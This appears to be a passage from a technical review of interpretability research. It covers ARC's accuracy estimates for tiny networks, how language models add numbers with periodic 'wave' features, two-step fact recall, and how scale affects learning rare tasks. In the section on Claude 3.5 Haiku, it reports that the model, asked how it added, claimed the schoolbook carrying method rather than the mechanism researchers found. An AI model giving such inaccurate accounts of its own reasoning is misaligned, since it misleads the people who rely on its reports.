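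Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the separate values it assumes nothing about. For a proof that checks every input, the count is 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion values.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
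| Checks a smaller set of inputs | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also reduces attention to its main pattern | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally left less of the network unexplained. They also gave weaker guarantees, because no explanation fits the weights exactly. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the position-dependent part of the attention scores in an ordinary ablation, accuracy did not drop. In a proof, however, they have to assume that every unexplained part takes the values that would lower accuracy the most.

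Suppose the right answer leads by 50 points, and 100 unexplained parts can each change the lead by 1 point in either direction. If the changes are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10 points, so the right answer should stay ahead. Without proof that they are unrelated, the researcher has to allow for a loss of 100 points and can't guarantee that it does. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of patternless errors a key obstacle to short proofs.

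For networks as small as these, checking every input already gives the exact accuracy, so a shorter proof is useful mainly for testing the explanation. It is also useful for comparing rival explanations, such as the matrix and coset accounts of how networks combine rearrangements of five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts missed. The 4 × 4 matrices move five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, as the rearrangements move the five objects. The neurons correspond to the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, which match the 25 possible facts of the form "the object in place i goes to place j". This account includes both the matrices and the cosets.

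To turn the explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues construct an idealised network that follows it exactly, and calculate the right answer's lead over the other answers. They then calculate how much the real network's deviations from the idealised one could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 points and the deviations can reduce it by at most 4, the real network must be right. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee, because the real network deviates too far from the idealised one, but it never makes the guarantee false.

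This method ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not derive any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. The guarantees for the remaining networks are weak, perhaps because those networks work differently, or perhaps because the explanation is right but the worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic.

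### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC ask for an estimate of a trained network's performance instead of a guarantee. In their view, an explanation of the network amounts to a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from sample runs. Such an estimate can allow for errors that cancel, so patternless errors do less harm than in a proof. But it has to be close to the truth. If a network is 99.9% accurate, an estimate of 70% is wrong, even though a guarantee of at least 70% would still be valid.

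Crude mechanistic estimates are easy to make. If a network chooses among ten answers, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC grades estimates in two ways.

One grade compares the estimate's error with the computing it takes. The benchmark is random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. Take ARC's 432-parameter network, which is 95.3% accurate. Running it once takes about 2,600 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 26 million. The result is typically off by

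√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) = 0.0021

or about 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate with the same budget has to come equally close. It also has to do so on average over many networks, because a lucky guess of 95% would come close for this one. ARC suggest adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy considerably and then averaging the squared error over the noisy versions. They conjecture that some mechanistic method can match sampling at any budget, if it receives suitable advice about the network.

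The stricter grade, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. A check that had an even chance of coming out as it did adds 1 bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The total is the surprise from all the checks in the explanation, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC calls the network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. For example, if training had singled out one random set of weights in a million, the optimisation would be about 20 bits.

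### Two numbers and ten parameters

The networks that ARC have studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. A network with d neurons and n inputs has d weights from the input to the neurons, d² weights between the neurons from one step to the next, and dn weights to the output scores:

parameters = d + d² + dn

| Neurons (d) | Inputs (n) | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
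|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

The accuracies are for inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

The 10-parameter network described at the start had weights set by hand and made no errors. The trained version gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong, and ARC's explanation predicts this error rate. The inputs are x₀ and x₁, and Δ is the score for "the second number is smaller" minus the score for "the first number is smaller". The network is right when Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

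A network of ReLU neurons without biases divides the plane of possible inputs into wedges that meet at the origin. Here there are six wedges, and in each of them

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, the larger coefficient is always the one that keeps the sign correct. If both numbers are positive and x₁ is larger, for instance, Δ is certain to be negative as long as a₁ is also larger than a₀.

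The line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, runs through the other two wedges. There, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer almost exactly on the line. The angle between the line and the network's own boundary is about half of 1/2,048 radians in each of the two wedges. Inputs from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the share of the full circle of 2π radians that falls in these gaps:

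(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. Computing it takes only a few operations, whereas random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to detect an error this rare.

The surprise totals about 40 bits. ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights between the neurons was larger or smaller than 1 in size. It counted another 4 bits for checking which coefficient was larger in four wedges, and 11 bits for each of the other two wedges, where the coefficients were nearly equal. Nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation went into the weights, so ARC can say only that 40 is plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients in those two wedges almost equal. The verdict that the network is fully understood therefore depends partly on judgement.

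### Why the method stops working

ARC examined the 10-parameter network almost by brute force, one wedge at a time. The number of such regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-parameter network applies 16 ReLUs at each of ten steps, and each ReLU is either active or inactive, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) possible patterns. That is far too many to check, even if most of them never occur. A list of separate checks would also take far more bits to write down than the weights, so ARC would not count it as an explanation.

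For the 32-parameter network, the researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, so one calculation could cover several regions. They made two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computing, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They also used what they learned to set the weights of a better network by hand, which was 99.99% accurate.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Neurons 2 and 4 are nearly independent of the others. When a new number x arrives, they change approximately as follows:

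- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Their sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds the previous maximum. Two more neurons use these values:

- new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)
- new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

For the first four numbers of an example sequence, the neurons take these values:

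| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, neuron 7 equals the largest number minus the latest one, 5 − 2 = 3. Neuron 6 follows the same rule but leaves out the number before the latest, here the 5. The largest remaining number is 3, so neuron 6 equals 3 − 2 = 1. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the number two places before the latest.

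ARC calls these values leave-one-out maxima. They are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built by hand a network with 22 neurons (726 parameters, by the formula above) that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of this design. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC have not explained have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The formulas above are also approximations, and ARC have not calculated how the errors accumulate. Their account therefore doesn't give an adequate estimate of the 95.3%. They have posed finding one as an open challenge, and would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks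 a major breakthrough.

### Attempts at the challenge

Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One fitted the values of four neurons, including neurons 1, 6 and 7, with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fits well, but it comes from observing the network as it runs, while ARC want the relationships deduced from the weights.

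Another reader, martin keane, set all inputs to zero except the two largest and found that the network was then always right. Removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so this network has much less redundancy than the one Tang and colleagues studied. With only two nonzero inputs, the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fairly stable. Once the pattern is known, every step is a weighted sum, and all later steps combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions. The output depends on only two or three dimensions of these matrices.

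This does simplify the problem, but it also removes the errors that a mechanistic estimate has to predict. The network fails on almost 5% of ordinary inputs and on none of the simplified ones, so the failures must come from the other eight numbers, which the analysis sets to zero.

No solution for the 432-parameter network appears to have been published since. A later ARC paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes a mechanistic method that beats sampling, but on networks with random weights and many neurons per layer. The method, cumulant propagation, tracks how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs, using averages, variances and further measures of shape. It needs fewer arithmetic operations than sampling for the same error, although some minor steps take up most of the running time. A trained network with 16 neurons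 is neither wide nor random, so the result does not directly apply to AlgZoo.

### Is the standard too strict?

ARC's standard arguably requires more than most people want to know. Someone who asks whether a network learned a rule does not need to know its accuracy to within a fraction of a percent. For example, the network of Exoo and colleagues clearly adds with a single module, although they found its accuracy by running it. A method could also meet ARC's standard without revealing a rule. ARC wants an automatic procedure that works for any network, and says "interpretability" may be the wrong word for it.

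The objection is convincing for networks that are almost always right and whose main parts have a known function. It is less convincing for the 432-parameter network, which gets about one input in 21 wrong and has 11 unexplained neurons. The known facts fit either a general rule that the network computes imprecisely or a mixture of partial rules that each work for some sequences.

ARC give several reasons for their choice. They attribute the field's neglect of small models partly to confusion over what counts as an explanation, and a numerical estimate gives researchers something to compare. They also think researchers practically have to understand these models fully before they can understand large ones. Their main practical interest is estimating the probability of rare events, which random samples usually miss.

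The carry shortcut in ten-digit addition illustrates this last reason. A network that looks back only five digits for a carry would probably get every sum in a random test of 10,000 right. But anyone who knew its procedure could calculate its error rate, which would be a mechanistic estimate, and could use the same knowledge to see that the network does not follow the full rule.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that still requires humans to be able to understand the explanation. They judge an explanation by its complexity (the length of its shortest description) and its faithfulness (how little correction it needs to match the network). The best explanation is the shortest one that stays within a chosen margin of error. It must also describe each part it covers well enough for someone to reconstruct what that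 part does.

ARC's checks on the 10-parameter network would not be enough here, because they can establish its accuracy without identifying what either neuron represents. An explanation in the sense of Gauderis and colleagues would include, for example, the fact that neuron A ends up active whenever the second number is larger. The complexity of an explanation is hard to measure, because a description that is simple for a mathematician may be long for someone else. Gauderis and colleagues therefore measure the complexity of the network's own structure instead, which they can calculate without consulting a reader.

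## Whether large language models use the same algorithms

A 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers has little practical use, so explaining how it works matters mainly if the explanation also holds for the large models that people use. Chughtai and colleagues describe a universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, so that findings from small models carry over to large ones. They argue that if the hypothesis is false, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but should put more effort into automated tools that examine large models directly.

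### The same circuits or the same ingredients

Strictly, the claim is that two networks of different sizes learn the same circuits when trained on the same task. Language models don't quite meet that condition, because they are trained to predict all kinds of text, and sums are a tiny share of it. Looking for a modular-addition circuit in a language model therefore tests a stronger claim, that the circuit also appears when the task is one of very many.

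A weaker claim is that networks share components, such as storing numbers as waves with a few periods. Networks can use the same component differently, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do with numbers on a circle.

"Strong" and "weak" universality have no settled meaning. Chughtai and colleagues call universality weak when networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. Barez and colleagues call it weak when networks share algorithms, even if their internal representations differ, and strong when the representations converge. The evidence on arithmetic is largely of networks that use the same waves but add them differently. Under Barez and colleagues' definitions, such networks show the convergence required for strong universality but do not qualify as weakly universal.

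### Waves in almost every model

A token is a piece of text that a model treats as one symbol. Many language models have a separate token, with its own embedding, for each number from 0 to 999. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a Fourier transform of these embeddings and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same peaks appeared in a Fourier transform of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than numbers such as 47.

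A peak is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the pattern. For example, an embedding could give each number n a single value, n/2 if n is even and (n + 1)/2 if it is odd. The numbers 0 to 5 would get the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The values for odd numbers lie slightly above the trend, which produces a peak at period 2. But 1 and 2 share a value, and so do 3 and 4, so no threshold separates odd from even numbers. For the numbers 0 to 999, the best threshold classifies 501 of the 1,000 correctly.

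Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen at any period and observed it in practice. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 96 for remainders after division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than guessing.

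Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from peaks. The criticism is fair when peaks are the only evidence, but it is weaker against Nanda and colleagues, who also traced the waves through the weights and showed that accuracy collapsed without them.

The waves also have different origins. In a network trained only on addition modulo 113, they come from the wrap-around in the task, and their frequencies vary between training runs. In language models, the periods match the decimal system. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs, the peaks remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The usable structure seems to come from the contexts in which numbers appear together.

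### A helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock method in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models computed a + b for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They found that the models' internal values for a number a approximately follow a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. It has nine coordinates, namely a itself and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100,

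cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T)

To see how this could help with 36 + 59, take the period-10 circle. On it, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, where the numbers ending in 5 lie. If a network scores each possible answer as the Clock does and weights the four periods equally, the scores are:

| Answer | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
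|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The long wave gives the rough size of the answer but hardly distinguishes 95 from 94. The short waves determine the last digit but don't distinguish 95 from 85. Because 100 is a multiple of every period, only the straight part of the helix separates 95 from 195.

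To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with a different first number and overwrote the internal values for that number. Inserting the true values for the original number, *a*, raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34 points. Inserting only the nine-coordinate helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a nine-coordinate summary from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

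They also traced the steps of the computation in GPT-J. A few attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with formulas based on the helix preserved roughly three quarters of their performance.

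Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of waves that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. This step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, so their evidence for the Clock is weaker than their evidence for the input and output of the calculation. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. They tentatively attribute this to Llama's different type of neuron layer.

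### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics".

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers first found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on the arithmetic problems it gets right. They then picked the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 for each operation. Many of these respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number.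 Each neuron raises the score of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but together they give it the highest score.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the neurons to at least one such type. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the matching problems from 95% by an average of 29 points, and had less effect on other problems. Each problem matches several types, so the remaining neurons often still produced the correct answer. On problems the model got wrong, the matching neurons contributed less to the correct answer, although there were slightly more of them.

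Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and saw the heuristics build up gradually, without replacing an earlier mechanism. This differs from the usual account of grokking, but they began at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint at which the model did arithmetic well, so they would have missed any sudden change before then.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced its neurons with 30 million more interpretable features, traced which features influenced which others, and checked the result by changing features in the original model.

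To compute 36 + 59, the model uses two parallel paths. In one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" produce the estimate "the sum is about 92". In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 produce "the sum ends in 5". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works without a separate carry, provided the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is not the method found in its features.

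The last-digit path is a lookup table with entries such as "6 and 9 give 5", and the model uses the same entries elsewhere. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

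### Where the three accounts agree

Two of the studies examined both GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement. Part of it comes from describing the models at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 picks out one point on the period-10 circle, and a neuron that responds to even numbers picks out one point at period 2. Nikankin and colleagues may therefore be counting different readings of a few waves as separate heuristics. The two paths in Claude resemble the long and short waves in the table above, although Lindsey and colleagues did not test for a helix.

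Two studies support this reading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the last digit of a sum, for its tens digit and for remainders such as odd or even. The first two kinds match features reported for Claude. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, add numbers. Each group of these neurons computes the sum for a wave with one period.

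Researchers still disagree about whether the parts amount to one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of the mechanism, and the helix falls short on some tasks. The helix accounted for 7.05 of 7.45 points when GPT-J subtracted 23, but only 5.16 of 7.86 when it multiplied by 1.5, where the statistical summary accounted for 6.65. It is also unclear whether the last digit comes from a table or from adding angles. Both methods give identical answers for ten digits, and testing the model on held-out sums would be hard because it has probably read most sums of two-digit numbers.

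### Months without a twelve-month clock

Questions about months test the strict claim more directly. "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12, and language models represent the months as points on a circle. They might answer by rotating along it, as networks trained on modular addition do. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with months, weekdays and hours. For shifts of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

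Llama turned out to do something else. It adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. The evidence comes mainly from moving internal values between prompts:

- Copying them from the August question into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never a month.
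- Copying them from 6 + 8 into a month question made it answer February. Across all three kinds of question, this worked at least 40% of the time.
- Month questions with totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both totals stand for September. A network that added modulo 12 could not tell them apart.

The extra 100 fits the table of waves, where 95 and 195 have equal scores. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds place for such questions. The circle of months exists at the word "August", but at the position where the model gives its answer, it could not be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had added the numbers. Mistakes often happen during the conversion. For month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied values still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

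Llama thus solves a modular-addition problem using periodic features, as the specialised networks do, but with different periods and a different algorithm. This may be because a network trained only on sums modulo 12 does not need to represent the number 14, while a language model already needs ordinary addition for many other purposes. Llama reuses one addition module, much as the network of Exoo and colleagues used a single module for written-out numbers and variables.

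In the steering experiments, Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by editing only the waves, but they had to make the waves ten times as large as normal. Other parts of the model probably also carry information about the sum.

### Carries

Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder has two neurons that detect carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports an explicit carry in another specialised network, a transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The answers are written with a space before each digit, and the network stores the incoming carry at that space. The paper argues that large language models have been trained on data that never forced them to develop a systematic carry.

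Work on large models suggests that they may use a less reliable version of the tiny adder's algorithm. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. When models get a ten-digit sum wrong, a digit is typically off by one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to noise that pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary. The tiny adder avoids this mistake because its neurons apply a sharp threshold, though it needed training on sums with many carries to put that threshold in the right place.

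### Two-step facts

Researchers can also compare specialised networks with language models on the task of combining facts. A model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born. Michelle, who links the two facts, is called the bridge. In the report's terms, F is looking up one fact and using the result to look up another.

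An ordinary transformer has trouble with this because each layer has its own weights. It tends to retrieve the first fact in early layers, and if the second fact is stored only in early layers too, the bridge is available too late to retrieve it. A transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly can retrieve the second fact on a later pass.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. It learned every fact individually, but saw two-step questions about only 95% of them. The test questions combined facts from the remaining 5%. The paper doesn't report the network's size, but the facts alone contain about 440,000 bits. Storing them takes over 120,000 parameters, even at the highest storage density reported earlier.

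The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge began to appear in its middle layers for the test questions, but the network learned to use it only later. Its answers settled after a million steps. The network already used this route for the 95% of facts that had appeared in two-step questions, and grokking gradually connected the other facts to it. When He and colleagues added training questions that paired each withheld fact with a familiar one, in both positions, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps.

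A third training set added such questions only for facts in the second position. Accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the correct bridge did not appear in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. They looked for the bridge by decoding internal values into entity names, which could miss a bridge stored in another form, but a second experiment makes their interpretation more convincing.

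They trained the finished networks further on 2,000 new facts, without any two-step questions about them. If a network had learned to look up any fact and then any other, the new facts should have worked in both positions. A new fact often worked immediately in the first position but failed in the second, even though the network had found the correct bridge. New facts worked in the second position only after another long period of training or many more examples. The fake-grokked network learned the new facts individually but could not combine them with old ones.

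The network had therefore learned a compositional rule for the facts it was trained to combine, but only half of that rule extended to new facts. This may be because training on a single fact teaches the network to find it when the question names the entity, but not when the network has computed the entity internally in an earlier step.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same kind of route in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". The model also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, in parallel with the two-step route.

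This is good evidence that the model uses a bridge, but it does not test a held-out combination. Many texts mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together, so the model could have connected these facts during training. Language models often fail to combine facts that they learned separately, which He and colleagues cite as the "curse of two-hop reasoning". Both results are compatible with the limited transfer in He and colleagues' own network. Lindsey and colleagues also describe their examples as selected successes, since their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

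### What carries over

| Finding in specialised networks | Evidence from large language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers stored as waves | Found in every model that Fu and colleagues examined, with decimal periods |
| A circle for the sum as well as for the inputs | Found in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama |
| Multiplication of waves, as in the Clock | Not isolated in GPT-J |
| Addition modulo the length of the cycle | Not used by Llama for months, weekdays or hours |
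| One adding module for several kinds of question | Found in Llama, with similar reuse in Claude |
| Two-step recall through a bridge | Found in Claude, alongside a direct route |
| New facts work in the first step but fail in the second | Not tested in these studies |
| Matrices or cosets for combining rearrangements | Not tested in these studies |
| An accuracy estimate derived from the weights | Not attempted in these studies |

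The evidence that networks share ingredients is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they arrive at the same circuits. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares two models that process computer code, supports this conclusion. It reports that both models had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but handled them at different depths and built them up differently across layers. A comparison of only two models can't show which difference in their training was responsible.

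Most of the matches also concern specialised networks with more than 200,000 parameters. The comparison is less direct for tiny networks. Pearce and colleagues' 3,216-parameter network uses waves, but Zarechnev's adder places its ten digits on an arc of only 69°, so they never wrap around as they do on the period-10 circle. The studies that traced how language models compute a sum used models released in 2024 or earlier, so it is an open question whether newer models still add this way.

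## What changes with size and with many tasks at once

Each tiny network described so far used all of its parameters and training steps for one task. A language model learns many tasks at once, which can make a rule easier or harder to learn. Maximum and addition share structure, and training on both let a smaller network learn addition than training on addition alone. Tasks that share no structure compete for the same neurons, and a network may then never learn a rule even if it has more than enough capacity for it.

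### Competition for neurons

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first studied this competition in a simple setting. Their networks learned 32 tasks at once, each of which was to predict some numbers from others. The tasks occurred with different frequencies and shared one layer of N units. Each task depended on many features of the input, some more important than others. Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest average error keeps the N features with the highest utility:

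utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature

Suppose there are only two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%. In both, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The utilities are then:

| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

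A network with four units does best by using all of them for the common task, so it learns nothing about the rare one. Trained on the rare task alone, the same network would learn that task's four main features, which account for 87% of the variation in the answers. When the tasks are mixed, the network learns the rare task's first feature only if it has a fifth unit, because 0.050 is more than 0.038.

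The theorem describes the best possible network, but gradient descent also has to reach it. Common tasks change the weights only to the extent that the network does not yet fit them. In a wide network these changes soon become small, so whatever the network learns from a rare example stays in the weights. In a narrow network the common tasks keep changing the weights and soon undo what the network learned from the rare example. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

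To observe the loop, they withheld the rare task for a long stretch, such as 1,280 steps, and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch and forgot nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next. Ten times as much training did not lower the narrow networks' error, so they were not simply learning more slowly.

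### Rare tasks in language models

The answers in these 32 tasks are weighted sums of the inputs, so there is no rule about combinations to learn. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with OLMo, a family of openly published language models, in sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They chose 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and invented two tasks for pairs of them. One was to compare the tokens by a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. They used half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs for training and half for testing, and inserted the training pairs into ordinary text at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

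Larger models learned the tasks from much less frequent examples than smaller models needed, and they also answered the held-out pairs correctly. On modular addition, grokking occurred only in the larger models and only when examples were more frequent. Frequency mattered a great deal at every size. At one pair every ten batches, a run of 50,000 steps contains about 5,000 pairs, so each training pair appears about once, which would hardly be enough to learn the rule even for a network trained on nothing else.

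The models that succeeded had learned something like the structures found in specialised networks. For modular addition, their internal values contained waves, and for the comparison task, the tokens lay in order along a line. Larger models developed these structures faster.

Huang and colleagues also measured the competition in the comparison task directly. They selected the neurons most involved in the task and calculated which direction their weights should move to improve it. They then compared this with the direction a batch of training data pushed the weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, batches with inserted pairs scored 0.08 and ordinary text scored almost exactly 0, so ordinary text did not interfere with the task's neurons. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text scored 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, and the total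 varied widely from batch to batch, so text about other things was pushing the weights back and forth along the direction the task needed.

The failures on modular addition are probably not due to a lack of parameters. Even the smallest OLMo model has over a thousand times as many parameters as the 3,216-parameter network of Pearce and colleagues, which learned a similar task when trained on that task alone. The number of parameters needed to learn a rule in isolation is therefore a poor predictor of how large a language model must be to learn it. Huang and colleagues note that adding more examples of a task may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

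One could still suspect that the small models would catch up with enough text. Huang and colleagues answer with a standard formula for how a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

loss = L₀ + A/N^0.46 + B/D^0.51

Unlimited data removes the formula's last term but not the middle one. If the developers of a large model balance size and data as well as their computing budget allows, the formula implies that a model up to about four times smaller can match it given enough data, but that an even smaller one never can. Huang and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold for unlimited data. They tested no models above 4 billion parameters, and they regard their account as one of several explanations for why size helps.

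### Unseen combinations in larger networks

Size has a different effect when the tasks are built from shared parts. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built such tasks from a set of modules, each a table of weights. To make a task, they multiplied each of a few modules by a strength between 0.5 and 1 and added the results. The sum supplies the input weights of a small ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose output is the correct answer for each input. With 16 modules and at most three per task, there are 16 + 120 + 560 = 696 possible selections.

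The network being trained receives the input and a description of the task, and has to produce the same answer. In the terms used earlier, g gives each module's weights, and F adds them and runs the resulting network. The modules also have synergy, because the addition happens before the ReLU. For example, if two modules give a single neuron with input 1 the weights 1 and −1, the neuron outputs 1 and 0 with each module alone, and ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 with both. The interaction contrast is therefore 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

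Redhardt and colleagues tested ordinary networks without attention on module combinations missing from training. Performance improved with more neurons, more layers and more training tasks. In the version with 16 modules, the networks' predictions explained practically all of the variation in the correct answers when the task description named the modules, whether as numbers or in words. When the description gave only a few inputs with their answers, the predictions still explained 97%. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

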